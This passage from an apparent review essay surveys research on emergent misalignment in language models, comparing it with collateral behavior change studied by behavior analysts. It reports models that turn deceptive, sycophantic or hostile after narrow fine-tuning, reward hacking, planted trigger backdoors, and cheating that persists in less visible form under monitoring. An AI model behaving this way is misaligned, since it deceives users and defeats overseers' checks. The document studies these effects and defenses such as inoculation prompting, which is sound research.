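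The second control is more informative. The flawed code was nearly the same in both conditions, so the code alone cannot explain why one copy started praising dictators. The situation was different, though. A programmer who slips a flaw into a stranger's website is doing harm, while one who writes the same flaw at a teacher's request is doing as asked. Perhaps the model learned something from the training about what sort of assistant would write such a reply, and applied it to every subject.

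The control has not worked in every model. Nadaf repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller model, and collected 400 answers from each trained copy. The original model gave no misaligned answers. The copies trained on insecure code gave them 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and the copies trained on the educational version gave them 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time. The educational framing therefore did not protect this model. It may have made the model slightly worse, but these rates amount to only about 7 to 32 answers out of 400, too few to be good evidence of a difference.

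Nadaf also used a more sensitive measure, the probability that the model gives to a harmful answer compared with a harmless one. On this measure, the first training step on insecure code moved the model toward harmful answers slightly more than the first step on the educational version did. The difference was about 7 percent of the movement shared by both versions. The framing evidently mattered a lot in GPT-4o, but that result does not show how much it matters in other models.

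### Bad advice and odd tastes

Models trained on insecure code often answer ordinary questions incoherently. To get clearer results, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, all written by other language models. Each dataset covers one subject but led models to give harmful answers on others. They also got the effect with a very small adapter, an extra set of numbers that researchers train while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

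Bad advice seems to induce misalignment more strongly than insecure code does, at least in openly available models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight such models on thirteen datasets and asked each the eight questions used by Betley and colleagues. The models gave misaligned answers 18 percent of the time on average after training on incorrect financial advice, but the figure was 0.00 after training on insecure code, the dataset that made the effect famous. Other tests did show some change after the insecure code training.

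Language models wrote most of these datasets, so traces of the model that wrote the data, rather than the bad advice, could have caused the spread. Cloud and colleagues call this kind of transfer subliminal learning. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced it by telling GPT-4.1 to love owls and then having it produce about 30,000 lists of random numbers. They trained an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 on the lists. When asked for its favorite animal, that copy said "owl" 25 percent of the time, up from about 10 percent, although the training data never mentioned owls.

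In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that people had written to chemistry questions on a public website. They made one dataset from the most upvoted answer to each question and another from the most downvoted. Training on the unpopular answers produced broad misalignment, so the effect does not depend on machine-written data. Training on the popular answers produced some misalignment too, though less, so part of the effect came from fine-tuning on chemistry answers regardless of their quality. Qi and colleagues had earlier found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can slightly weaken a model's safety training.

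Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also cause broad misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos or Soviet-era housing blocks. The model became misaligned on unrelated questions, while a copy trained to express popular tastes did not. Because these tastes are harmless, the result cannot simply be a case of harmful behavior spreading from one area to others. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats the odd answers as signs of ill will. Another possibility is that unpopular tastes and hostile opinions often come from the same kinds of writer in the text the model was first trained on. Neither explanation would have let anyone predict the result with confidence.

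### Reward hacking

A model engages in reward hacking when it scores well without doing the task. Suppose a programming problem asks for a function that finds the largest number in a list, and the test uses the list 3, 9, 4. A function that always returns 9 passes the test but gives the wrong answer for any list whose largest number isn't 9.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on low-stakes examples of this kind of cheating led to broader misalignment, even though the cheating looks trivial next to advice that could injure someone. Tan and colleagues reused the same examples and got the effect in GPT-4.1 and, more weakly, in GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A matched dataset in which the replies did the tasks honestly had no such effect, which rules out the possibility that any training on those tasks would cause the misalignment.

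In both of these experiments, the researchers gave the model finished examples to copy. In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes its own attempts, a scoring program grades them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the scoring program is flawed, the model can learn to cheat even though nobody wrote a bad example. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in November 2025 that this cheating, called reward hacking, also led to broader misalignment when a model learned it in the kind of training a company uses for its real products. This is more worrying because a developer can leave insecure code out of a dataset but cannot easily make every test impossible to cheat.

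### Asking for the unwanted behavior

If insecure code does less damage when the user has asked for it, as the security-course control suggests, developers could limit the damage by adding such a request to training data that they cannot clean up. Two groups developed this idea independently in 2025 and settled on a common name, inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to produce the unwanted behavior during training and leave it out when the model is in use.

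Tan and colleagues began with harmless habits. They had the answers to short arithmetic problems rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers uses both habits in ordinary conversation. They then trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an instruction that covered only one of the habits.

Researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on answers in capitalized Spanish. When the training data included the instruction "You always respond in Spanish," the copy later answered in capitalized English 35 percent of the time under a standard instruction, and 75 percent of the time when also asked to be concise. When the training data instead included an instruction to use capitals, the copy answered in uncapitalized Spanish 100 and 96 percent of the time under the same two conditions. A copy trained without either instruction showed one habit without the other in no more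 than about 4 percent of its answers. The training instruction therefore determined which habit carried over to later answers, although the two had always appeared together in training.

The explanation that Tan and colleagues favor is that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to reduce a quantity called the loss, which for each word is

loss = −ln(*p*),

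where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word in the training answer. Suppose a model would start its reply in Spanish with a probability of only .01. The loss is 4.6, and training pushes hard toward Spanish. If an instruction has already raised the probability to .95, the loss is 0.05. The push on the score for that word is proportional to 1 − *p*, so it falls from 0.99 to 0.05, about a twentieth of what it was. The model has little left to learn about speaking Spanish and still has to learn the capitals.

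An experiment with invented characters supports this account. The researchers taught a model that it speaks German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob." They then trained it further on German answers. When the instruction during this second stage was neutral, the model began to speak German as Bob too. When the instruction was "You are Alice," the model still spoke Spanish as Bob. The Alice instruction made no difference to a model that had skipped the first stage and so had not learned to associate Alice with German. A similar experiment with capitals worked less well, so the explanation does not reliably predict whether the method will work.

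Including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning nearly eliminated emergent misalignment, in which models give misaligned answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code, reward hacks or unpopular tastes. The models still learned the habits they were taught. For example, those trained on insecure code still wrote highly insecure code without the instruction.

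The content of the instruction mattered. A version explaining that the model often wrote code with subtle errors but was otherwise helpful and honest worked, while a placebo with nearly the same wording but no mention of errors did not. Wording also mattered, in ways that are hard to explain. "You are malicious" brought misaligned answers close to zero, while "You are evil" was much less effective.

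### Cheating, flattery and insults

Tan and colleagues mainly studied whether the harm spread. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested in four cases whether a model could still learn something useful from flawed data.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that all cheated by passing only the visible test. They added instructions, such as one asking for code that would fail on every other input. With two of the four instructions, the trained model solved more problems properly than it had before training, despite having seen no honest solutions. They think it learned the format of code and how to follow instructions from the examples without adopting the cheating. Unrelated instructions, such as a request not to use a particular programming language, worked much worse.

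In another case, the researchers trained a model to rate restaurant reviews, which they chose so that those mentioning ambiance were always favorable. In the test, reviews mentioning ambiance were the less favorable ones, so a model that used ambiance as a shortcut for predicting a high rating would do badly. Adding an instruction during training that described the shortcut recovered most of the lost accuracy.

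They also trained a small model on arithmetic conversations in which the user was always right and the model always agreed, which taught it to agree with wrong answers too. An instruction to behave as if the user's solution was correct reduced this flattery, but it was far less effective when "Behave" was changed to "Respond." In the last case, they trained a model on persuasive but insulting replies from Reddit. With four of five instructions, the model's replies were less abusive than with a warning added only at the test.

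Since small changes in wording matter so much, developers need a way to choose an instruction. Wichers and colleagues propose testing each candidate before training and picking the one that elicits the most unwanted behavior. The correlation between how strongly an instruction elicited the behavior and how well it later prevented it was .90 for the restaurant reviews, .69 for the insults, and .57 for both flattery and one of the cheating models. At .57, the test accounts for about a third of the variation, which is enough to discard poor candidates but not to find the best.

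The test is least helpful in experiments on emergent misalignment, where it is most needed. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions asking for the unwanted behavior often fail to produce it in these experiments, perhaps because a model with safety training refuses to follow them. The best of ten rewordings was "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor," which may have worked because it gives the model a role to play.

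### What inoculation leaves behind

An inoculated model can still misbehave. Tan and colleagues tested their inoculated insecure-code models under various instructions. The models behaved well with no instruction, or when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. More surprisingly, "You write insecure code" also brought it back, and even "You write secure code" did to some degree. Neither of these two instructions mentions harming anyone, and developers could innocently include something like "You write secure code" in a programming product.

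The models from the security-course control have the same weakness. Tan and colleagues found that these models wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the classroom setting. They also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions a small fraction of the time when the instruction "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" preceded the questions. The original model gave none under the same instruction, so the instruction alone does not explain the misaligned answers. The educational framing apparently confined the broad change to situations resembling the training, which the original eight questions did not test.

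In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues tested three common remedies for broad misalignment: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on helpful and harmless answers afterward, and inoculation prompting. Each reduced misalignment on the standard questions. But when a prompt contained a feature that acted as a trigger, the models were as broadly misaligned as those that had received no remedy. The researchers warn that triggers can be hard to guess in advance. A developer who tests only the standard questions could therefore release a model without noticing that it is still misaligned.

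Inoculation can still be useful, because a model that misbehaves only after an unusual prompt is better than one that misbehaves at any time, provided its developers know about the problem. They should test the model with instructions that resemble the training data, since those are the most likely triggers.

The method can also work against deliberately planted triggers. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code, each marked with a special string, with 6,000 examples of secure code. The trained model was misaligned when the string appeared and well behaved otherwise. An instruction describing the model as malicious only when it saw "an unusual token" largely prevented the misalignment, even though it did not identify the string. A developer could therefore use such an instruction without knowing which examples someone had tampered with. The plain instruction about malice helped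 little because it described the wrong behavior.

Wichers and colleagues add that developers have to know what behavior they want to prevent, which is difficult when the worry is unforeseen side effects. Their preliminary tests suggested that inoculation's protection may weaken as training continues. In two of the six models they tested, inoculation also made the model more willing to misbehave when asked to. Both groups studied only training on finished examples. Azarbal and colleagues have tried a related method in reinforcement learning, and Tan and colleagues describe it as effective against some kinds of cheating.

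### Good examples and rapid realignment

Training on a narrow set of good examples might improve a model on many subjects, but the evidence for this is thinner than the evidence that bad examples do broad harm. The popular chemistry answers used by Zhang and colleagues were good examples, yet they made models somewhat worse. Domingues and colleagues trained models on good replies to the same prompts they had paired with bad ones, and found almost no change in misalignment on average. The models had room to improve, because they gave deceptive answers to many of the test questions before training.

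Good examples seem to improve a model more if bad examples have already changed it. Several researchers had reported that a little good data could reverse emergent misalignment, and Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined this claim in *An Emergent Mirage*. They used 6,000 questions about money, each with one risky answer and one safe answer. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. In other runs, they started with the safe answers. Throughout, they asked the model eight ordinary questions and collected 50 answers to each.

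Training on risky advice sharply increased misaligned answers to the unrelated questions, as earlier studies had found. Training on only 40 examples of safe financial advice then removed most of the misalignment, and the model stayed well behaved even when the researchers trained it on risky advice again. The safe examples seemed to have both reversed the misalignment and prevented it from returning.

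But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers rewrote them to be about the same length and repeated the experiment, the rapid return to aligned behavior largely disappeared, and further training on risky advice could make the model misaligned again. Much of the effect that seemed to come from the answers' safety had come from their length. The misaligned habits may have come with a short, blunt style, which the model stopped using as it learned to write longer answers, before it had learned anything about safety.

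Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier papers claimed. Their results justify this conclusion mainly for the cure, and the title's word "mirage" fits the apparent immunity better than the original effect. The matched answers did not eliminate the misalignment itself, and the researchers state that they have not shown the effect to be absent. All the experiments used one model, and most used one dataset.

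In other experiments, good and bad datasets can differ in length, format or vocabulary as well as in quality, and a model may respond to any of these differences. The comparison between insecure code and the same code requested for a course is strong partly because most of these features are the same in both datasets.

### Telling bad behavior from lost ability

There are also doubts about the measurements. The usual method relies on a few questions, one judge and one cutoff. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Gupta and colleagues in which switching judges or cutoffs considerably changed the rate for the same set of answers. Nadaf noticed that his judge used only about ten different scores, so a rate based on a cutoff of 30 depends largely on how often the judge picks one particular number.

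Ability lost during fine-tuning can look like misalignment. If a fine-tuned model tells someone to take the wrong dose of a medicine, the training may have made it malicious, or it may have made it less able to recall the right dose.

Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark to deal with these problems. Its 3,202 test items cover eight kinds of misaligned behavior: abusive language, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, invented facts and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two judges from different companies grade the answers. Separate tests measure ability in knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

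The benchmark excludes questions on the subject of the training. A model trained on insecure code is not tested on requests for malicious software, for instance, because bad answers there would only show that it had learned what it was trained to do. For twelve of the thirteen training datasets, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts with good replies. The controls hardly changed, so neither the prompts nor the test questions alone caused the misalignment.

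The main score is the increase in a behavior as a share of the largest increase possible:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer shows the behavior. The scale makes rare and common behaviors comparable, but it can also make an increase look larger than it is. If a model is deceptive in 60 percent of its answers before training and 77 percent afterward, the increase is 17 percentage points, but the score is 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43.

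The table gives Domingues and colleagues' results, averaged over the thirteen datasets. The last column is the change in ability test scores, in percentage points.

| Model | Average shift | Deception | Sycophancy | Weapons of mass destruction | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.176 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.080 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.036 | +1.0 |
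| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | 0.035 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.024 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | 0.053 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.000 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

Lost ability does not explain most of the increase in misalignment. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B became more misaligned even though they did slightly better on the ability tests after training. Ministral-3-14B is less clear. It had both the largest shift and the largest loss of ability, so some of its invented facts may be errors caused by lost ability.

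Many models also became less coherent. For Qwen3-8B, the share of coherent answers fell by about 27 percentage points. The benchmark discards incoherent answers, so that model's scores are based on fewer answers, which may be unrepresentative.

Larger models were not reliably less affected. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, changed second most. The two most recent models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least, but this may not mean that newer models resist the effect. Gemma-4-31B still became markedly more deceptive. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on anything, possibly for a technical reason that Domingues and colleagues point out. They fine-tuned each model through adapters, and because of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, the adapters reached a key mechanism, attention, in only 16 of its 64 layers. Another fine-tuning method might have had a larger effect.

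The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset. Their margins of error account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, so small differences between neighboring models in the table may disappear if the models are retrained.

### Uneven across behaviors and questions

"Broad" misalignment can affect some behaviors more than others. Deception increased in every model in the benchmark and was the largest shift for nine of the thirteen datasets. Help with weapons of mass destruction changed least. Gemma-3-4B became much more deceptive but hardly more sycophantic, whereas Ministral-3-14B did badly on both.

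A single rate does not show these differences. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of trained models with identical rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. In 68 percent of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. The eight questions give a fair idea of overall misalignment (the two measures correlate at .84), but they can miss a change completely. Training on insecure code increased discrimination by 0.18, and training on one dataset of incorrect mathematics increased deception by 0.31, although both had a rate of zero on the eight questions.

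The kind of training data affects how untrained behavior changes. Domingues and colleagues describe earlier work in which Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tended to make harmful recommendations.

Emergent misalignment also differs from no longer refusing harmful requests. Rao and colleagues gave their models a standard set of these requests and saw no strong sign of misalignment. The change appeared mainly in harmful answers to harmless questions. A company that tests a fine-tuned model only with harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb, could miss the problem.

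Even among harmless questions, some bring out far more misalignment than others. Zhang and colleagues report average harmlessness scores for individual questions that range from 73 to 99 out of 100 after fine-tuning. How well the model had answered a question before it had any safety training predicted its later score only weakly. The correlation between the two scores averaged about .30 on a set of 1,414 everyday questions, which accounts for roughly 9 percent of the variation. Zhang and colleagues could predict between 20 and 50 percent of the variation from the model's internal response to each question before the narrow fine-tuning, so some of the vulnerability is present before the model sees any bad examples.

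Zhang and colleagues also varied how quickly a model learned at different stages of training on risky financial advice. They hoped to find a schedule that taught the advice equally well but caused less misalignment on other questions. In most of their experiments, the better a model learned the advice, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. The apparent advantages of one schedule over another shrank toward zero as they increased the number of test questions.

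## How far the two cases are alike

A pupil may start hitting himself once kicking stops working, and a chatbot may praise dictators after training on insecure code. Nobody trained either change, but the resemblance may go no deeper than that. A few writers have compared behavior analysis with language models, though not on how untrained behavior changes along with trained behavior. A practicing behavior analyst who posts on the LessWrong forum as kade dale likens reward hacking to unintended reinforcement, since in both cases the learner finds the easiest way to earn the reward, whatever the designer intended. *Reasoning Machines and Mediational Theory*, a blog post from the international association of behavior analysts (ABAI), compares models that solve problems step by step with people who talk themselves through a problem. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of emergent misalignment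 with response generalization or response covariation, and no experiment has tested the one made here.

### What researchers have found inside models

Behavior analysts have to infer a response class from people's behavior and its consequences. Researchers who study language models can also observe and alter the processing between the question and the answer. As a model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. These vary with the text, while the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same. Some patterns of activations occur with particular kinds of content, and researchers can add or remove a pattern while the model runs to see how its answers change.

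OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) attributes emergent misalignment to one such pattern, a "misaligned persona" feature. A persona is a type of character a model can write as. Models learn from text by all sorts of people, so they have to be able to continue a careless or malicious writer's text as well as a kind writer's.

Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) give the technical account in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many simpler features, to compare activations before and after fine-tuning. Several of the features they found correspond to misaligned characters. A "toxic persona" feature had the most control over misalignment, and its activity could predict whether a model would turn out misaligned.

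Wang and colleagues found these features by studying models that fine-tuning had already changed, so the persona might accompany the damage without causing it. Nadaf first looked for the pattern in a copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that had no harmful fine-tuning. He had the model write an answer and then read it twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in the activations came from the description.

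He did this in four subjects, including programming and extreme sports, and kept the four directions that captured most of the difference in each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between subjects was 0.513. The expected overlap between two random sets of four directions is about 0.0008 (4/5120), because a layer of this model has 5,120 activations. Nadaf calls the shared part a persona subspace, and about 82 percent of it lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

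He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, after which 27.7 percent of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. When he removed the subspace from the activations throughout the fine-tuning, none were misaligned. When he instead removed a random subspace of the same size, 27.5 percent were. He also added the subspace to the original model in increasing amounts, and the rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent. Adding a random pattern of the same strength had no effect.

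These results suggest that the subspace is a cause of misalignment, but it is hard to tell what Nadaf removed, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. He may have taken away its ability to write as a bad character, or as any character, and he acknowledges that he can't tell which from his tests. The random control is also weaker than it appears, because a few random directions may carry much less of the model's activity than the persona directions do. When he removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about 36 percent, possibly because a model that is already misaligned has other ways of producing the same answers.

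*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to persona explanations in general and argues that researchers should study how the training data relate to a model's existing representations, instead of describing the model as if it were a person. Bandura made a similar complaint about explanations based on hidden conflicts. However, Nadaf did something close to taking his subspace out of one copy of a model and putting it into another, which no therapist could do with a patient's conflict. So something in those activations matters, even if "persona" turns out to be the wrong name for it.

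### Shared attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether training on different kinds of bad advice affects the same attention heads, the components of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They fine-tuned three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. For each copy, they found the pattern of activations that distinguished misaligned answers from aligned ones. They then transplanted the output of one head at a time from the copy into the original model and ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the original toward that pattern.

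The same three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If each top five had been drawn at random, all three would share even one head less than once in a thousand tries.

Haseeb and Tahir next replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with that of the same heads in the original model. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, out of 144 answers to nine questions. The last column is the average for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

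| Advice used in training | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers were no less coherent after the replacement. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between copies. When the researchers gave one copy the outputs of another copy's shared heads, those outputs had, on average, 59 to 119 percent of the effect that the copy's own outputs had on its preference between fixed answers.

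Nine questions is a small sample, and the researchers found the pattern using only answers from the medical copy, which may have made the copies look more alike than they are. The three copies also began as the same model. Haseeb and Tahir cite earlier work in which circuits for different tasks overlapped substantially, so a head that the copies share may not have the same function in each. The replacement results are better evidence of a shared function, but in the medical copy the advantage over random heads was only about 11 percentage points.

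### Apparent intent and shared consequences

If several kinds of bad advice work through some of the same components, it makes sense to treat the resulting behaviors as a class, though not as a functional response class, whose members share a consequence. Kicking and screaming form a functional class when both get a child out of arithmetic. Insecure code and praise for dictators have no such shared consequence, so if they belong together, it is because the same sort of writer might produce both.

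In GPT-4o, the security-course control supports this idea, since the flawed code was much the same but the apparent intent was different. Related evidence comes from models whose weights have not been changed, which can become misaligned within a single conversation if the prompt contains a series of harmful answers. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that such a prompt usually both exposes the model to harmful text and leaves a space for it to write the next answer in the series. The same text could instead arrive in a document that the model has looked up. The paper holds the harmful text fixed and varies how it is presented. As its title indicates, harmful content alone is not enough, and the effect depends partly on whether the prompt sets the model up to continue the pattern.

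Generalized imitation is a better precedent than the functional class. The children's trained and untrained actions were linked because both matched what the adult had just done. Misaligned answers may similarly be linked by being what a reckless or hostile writer would say.

Anyone can check whether a child's movement matches an adult's, but it is harder to judge what sort of writer would produce an answer, and explanations based on the implied writer can easily become circular. When GPT-4.1 became misaligned after training on examples expressing a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, one could say afterward that such tastes suggest an unpleasant author. A measurement like Nadaf's could make that claim testable. A researcher could measure how strongly a new set of examples activates the persona subspace and predict the amount of misalignment before fine-tuning the model.

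Surface form also matters. Rao and colleagues found that the length of the safe answers explained much of an apparent cure, and Nadaf's comparison of first training steps suggests a similar problem. The first step on ordinary, harmless chat pointed toward misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code. A version that kept the insecure code but broke its connection with the users' requests pointed that way even more. The classroom setting made only a small difference, so most of the early movement had nothing to do with intent.

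### Links that exist before training

For a very small training step, there is a simple approximation for how training on one answer changes the probability of another:

change in ln *p*(untrained answer) ≈ *η* × (**g**₁ · **g**₂).

Here *η* is the step size, **g**₁ lists how sensitive the log-probability of the trained answer is to each weight, and **g**₂ does the same for the untrained answer. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, with sensitivities of (3, 1) for the trained answer and (2, −1) for the untrained one. The sum is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. With a step of 0.01, the untrained answer's log-probability rises by 0.05, which makes that answer about 5 percent more likely than before. If its sensitivities were (1, −3), the sum would be zero and its probability would hardly change.

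This is much like Skinner's induction, except that the shared elements are weights rather than movements, so two answers can be closely linked even if they share no words.

The sensitivities exist before training starts, so a researcher can use them to calculate in advance how training will change the model's answers. Nadaf did a version of this calculation for 75 groups of test questions, and the results correlated at .77 to .80 with how far the model later moved toward misaligned answers on each group. But the educational version of the code gave a similar pattern. The calculation mostly identified questions on which almost any fine-tuning would change the model's answers.

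Zhang and colleagues made their predictions from a model's activations as it read each test question, without any answer. They measured how strongly the activations pointed along 150 random directions and fitted a regression that keeps only the more useful predictors. They could predict 20 to 50 percent of the variation in questions they had left out of the fitting.

They also studied how fine-tuning shifted the activations. Test questions that overlapped more with the training questions before fine-tuning shifted in more similar ways. Halfway through the model's layers, this overlap accounted for about 84 percent of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with about 3 percent for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, it accounted for only about 26 percent. These are changes inside the model, and a similar shift need not produce an equally harmful answer.

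Wahler's clusters are the obvious comparison because, by later accounts, behaviors that had varied together at baseline also changed together when he treated one of them. But Wahler grouped a boy's behaviors, while Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between questions, which are situations. A closer equivalent would use the eight kinds of misaligned behavior that Domingues and colleagues measure. Before any fine-tuning, a researcher could record deception, sycophancy, hostility and the others under many different instructions to see which rise and fall together. If the parallel holds, fine-tuning a model to deceive should most affect the behaviors that already varied with deception. Scatterplots like those of Pigott and colleagues would show whether fine-tuning had changed the relationship between the behaviors or only moved them along it.

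Varied examples may also help the effects of training spread in both cases, as practice with several types of screwdriver did for students. Nadaf divided a fixed amount of bad data among four subjects and found that the model moved further toward misaligned answers than the separate subjects would explain. The excess was about a tenth of the total movement. This evidence is weak, because the result reversed on another of his measures and the share of misaligned answers did not reliably differ between four subjects and one.

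Researchers cannot yet predict well how training on a new dataset will change a model's untrained behavior. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a survey failed to foresee emergent misalignment. Its explanation is that a model can learn the narrow task alone, but the general solution is more stable and efficient. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, which describes other cases of narrow training with broad effects, offers no general theory of which effect a dataset will have and suggests that such a theory may be hard to find. Behavior analysts have much the same difficulty predicting which untrained behaviors will change in a new child.

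### New questions and new answers

When a model trained on risky financial advice tells a bored user to do something dangerous, both the question and the answer differ from those in training. Each can also change without the other, so there are four possible cases, including the one where neither changes.

| | Risky advice, as in training | Another kind of answer, such as hostility to humans |
|---|---|---|
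| Question about money | The trained behavior | Resembles response generalization |
| Question on another subject | Resembles stimulus generalization | Resembles both |

Most of the striking examples of emergent misalignment belong in the bottom right cell of the generalization map. They differ from the training in both behavior and setting, like the new plurals the girl produced when she had to name unfamiliar objects. Giving bad medical advice after training on bad financial advice is a smaller change, and may be the same behavior in a new situation.

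Some apparent misalignment is only a trained style appearing where it doesn't belong. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a LessWrong post, describes a model that was trained on fiction and then answered serious questions as if it were writing a story. A judge marked many of these answers as misaligned. The post proposes reserving the term "emergent misalignment" for a broader change of personality, though it notes that the two can occur together. By the behavior analysts' definitions, the storytelling is closer to stimulus generalization than to response generalization.

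The triggers in *Conditional misalignment* show that the situation also controls when broad misalignment appears. An account based only on related answers would not explain why the prompt matters.

The top right cell would be the best evidence of response generalization, but researchers have paid little attention to it. Domingues and colleagues deliberately exclude it from their benchmark. A complementary test would be to ask the financial model only about money and count deception, insults and hostility in its answers, but not risky advice.

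### Time, consequences and imitation

The matching law describes how a child divides a limited amount of time. A language model has no such limit on its time, so writing insecure code for one user doesn't reduce the time it can spend advising another. Its possible outputs compete only within an answer, where the probabilities of all the possible next words must add up to 1, so when one rises, others fall.

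A child's untreated behaviors also continue to have consequences. But when researchers test a fine-tuned model, its weights are usually fixed and nobody scores its answers for training, so a misaligned answer receives no reinforcement. Competition for reinforcement, behavioral contrast and changes in how other people respond are among the main explanations for collateral change in children. None of them can explain why a model with fixed weights produces misaligned answers, such as the claim that machines should rule.

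This difference also affects the remedy. A therapist can teach a child to ask for a break because the child wants the break and will keep wanting it. There is no equivalent request to teach a model whose misaligned answers were never rewarded.

The training also differs. The insecure-code experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes from training with a reward. Supervised fine-tuning makes the words of someone else's answer more probable, without the model acting and then receiving a consequence. Response generalization is by definition an effect of reinforcement, so strictly speaking these experiments can't be examples of it. They can still be examples of collateral change, which requires only a procedure with a target.

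This objection does not apply to every case of emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues also found the effect after reinforcement learning in models that reason before they answer, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found it after models learned to cheat for reward. In these cases the model's own attempts earned scores, which is much closer to what happens to a child.

Imitation and reinforcement can also work in sequence. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a test environment for reward hacking in which a model first learned from examples, some of which showed cheating, and then went through reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed every cheating example from the first stage, cheating stayed near zero throughout the second, and the model's score for actually solving the problems reached about 0.78. Reinforcement can strengthen only behavior that occurs, and the model trained on the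 filtered examples rarely cheated, so there was little cheating to reward. A behavior analyst would expect the same of a child who had never seen anyone cheat and had not thought of it.

### When one form stops paying

When Sprague and Horner blocked one of a pupil's problem behaviors, others that served the same purpose increased. A model could show a similar pattern only if several forms of a behavior earned the same reward. Flawed scoring programs can create that situation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how training favors features such as excessive length and deferential formatting when they raise a score more easily than better reasoning would.

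Research on monitored models suggests that penalizing visible signs of cheating can leave the cheating in place in a less visible form.

The nearest published parallel with the blocked pupil is *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which describes a method that identifies a small set of a model's internal features behind emergent misalignment and discourages fine-tuning from changing them. This suppressed misalignment while the model still learned the narrow task. With longer training, however, misalignment could return, apparently because changes in earlier parts of the model bypassed the blocked features. Nadaf cites another penalty, applied to the pattern for an unwanted trait, that failed when training produced the trait through other patterns.

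In both cases the training still favored the bad examples, much as a pupil still wants attention after a teacher blocks one way of getting it. But the old outward behavior returned, so a pupil who hits with his left hand when someone holds his right would be a better comparison than one who switches from kicking to hitting himself.

For reinforcement learning, simple arithmetic gives a reason to expect a change of outward behavior too. Suppose a flawed program awards 1 point to any answer that contains a compliment, needless length or unnecessary headings. A model uses one of these in every answer, with compliments in 50 percent, length in 30 percent and headings in 20 percent. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, a training step changes the model's preference for option *i* by an amount proportional to

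*p*ᵢ × (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*),

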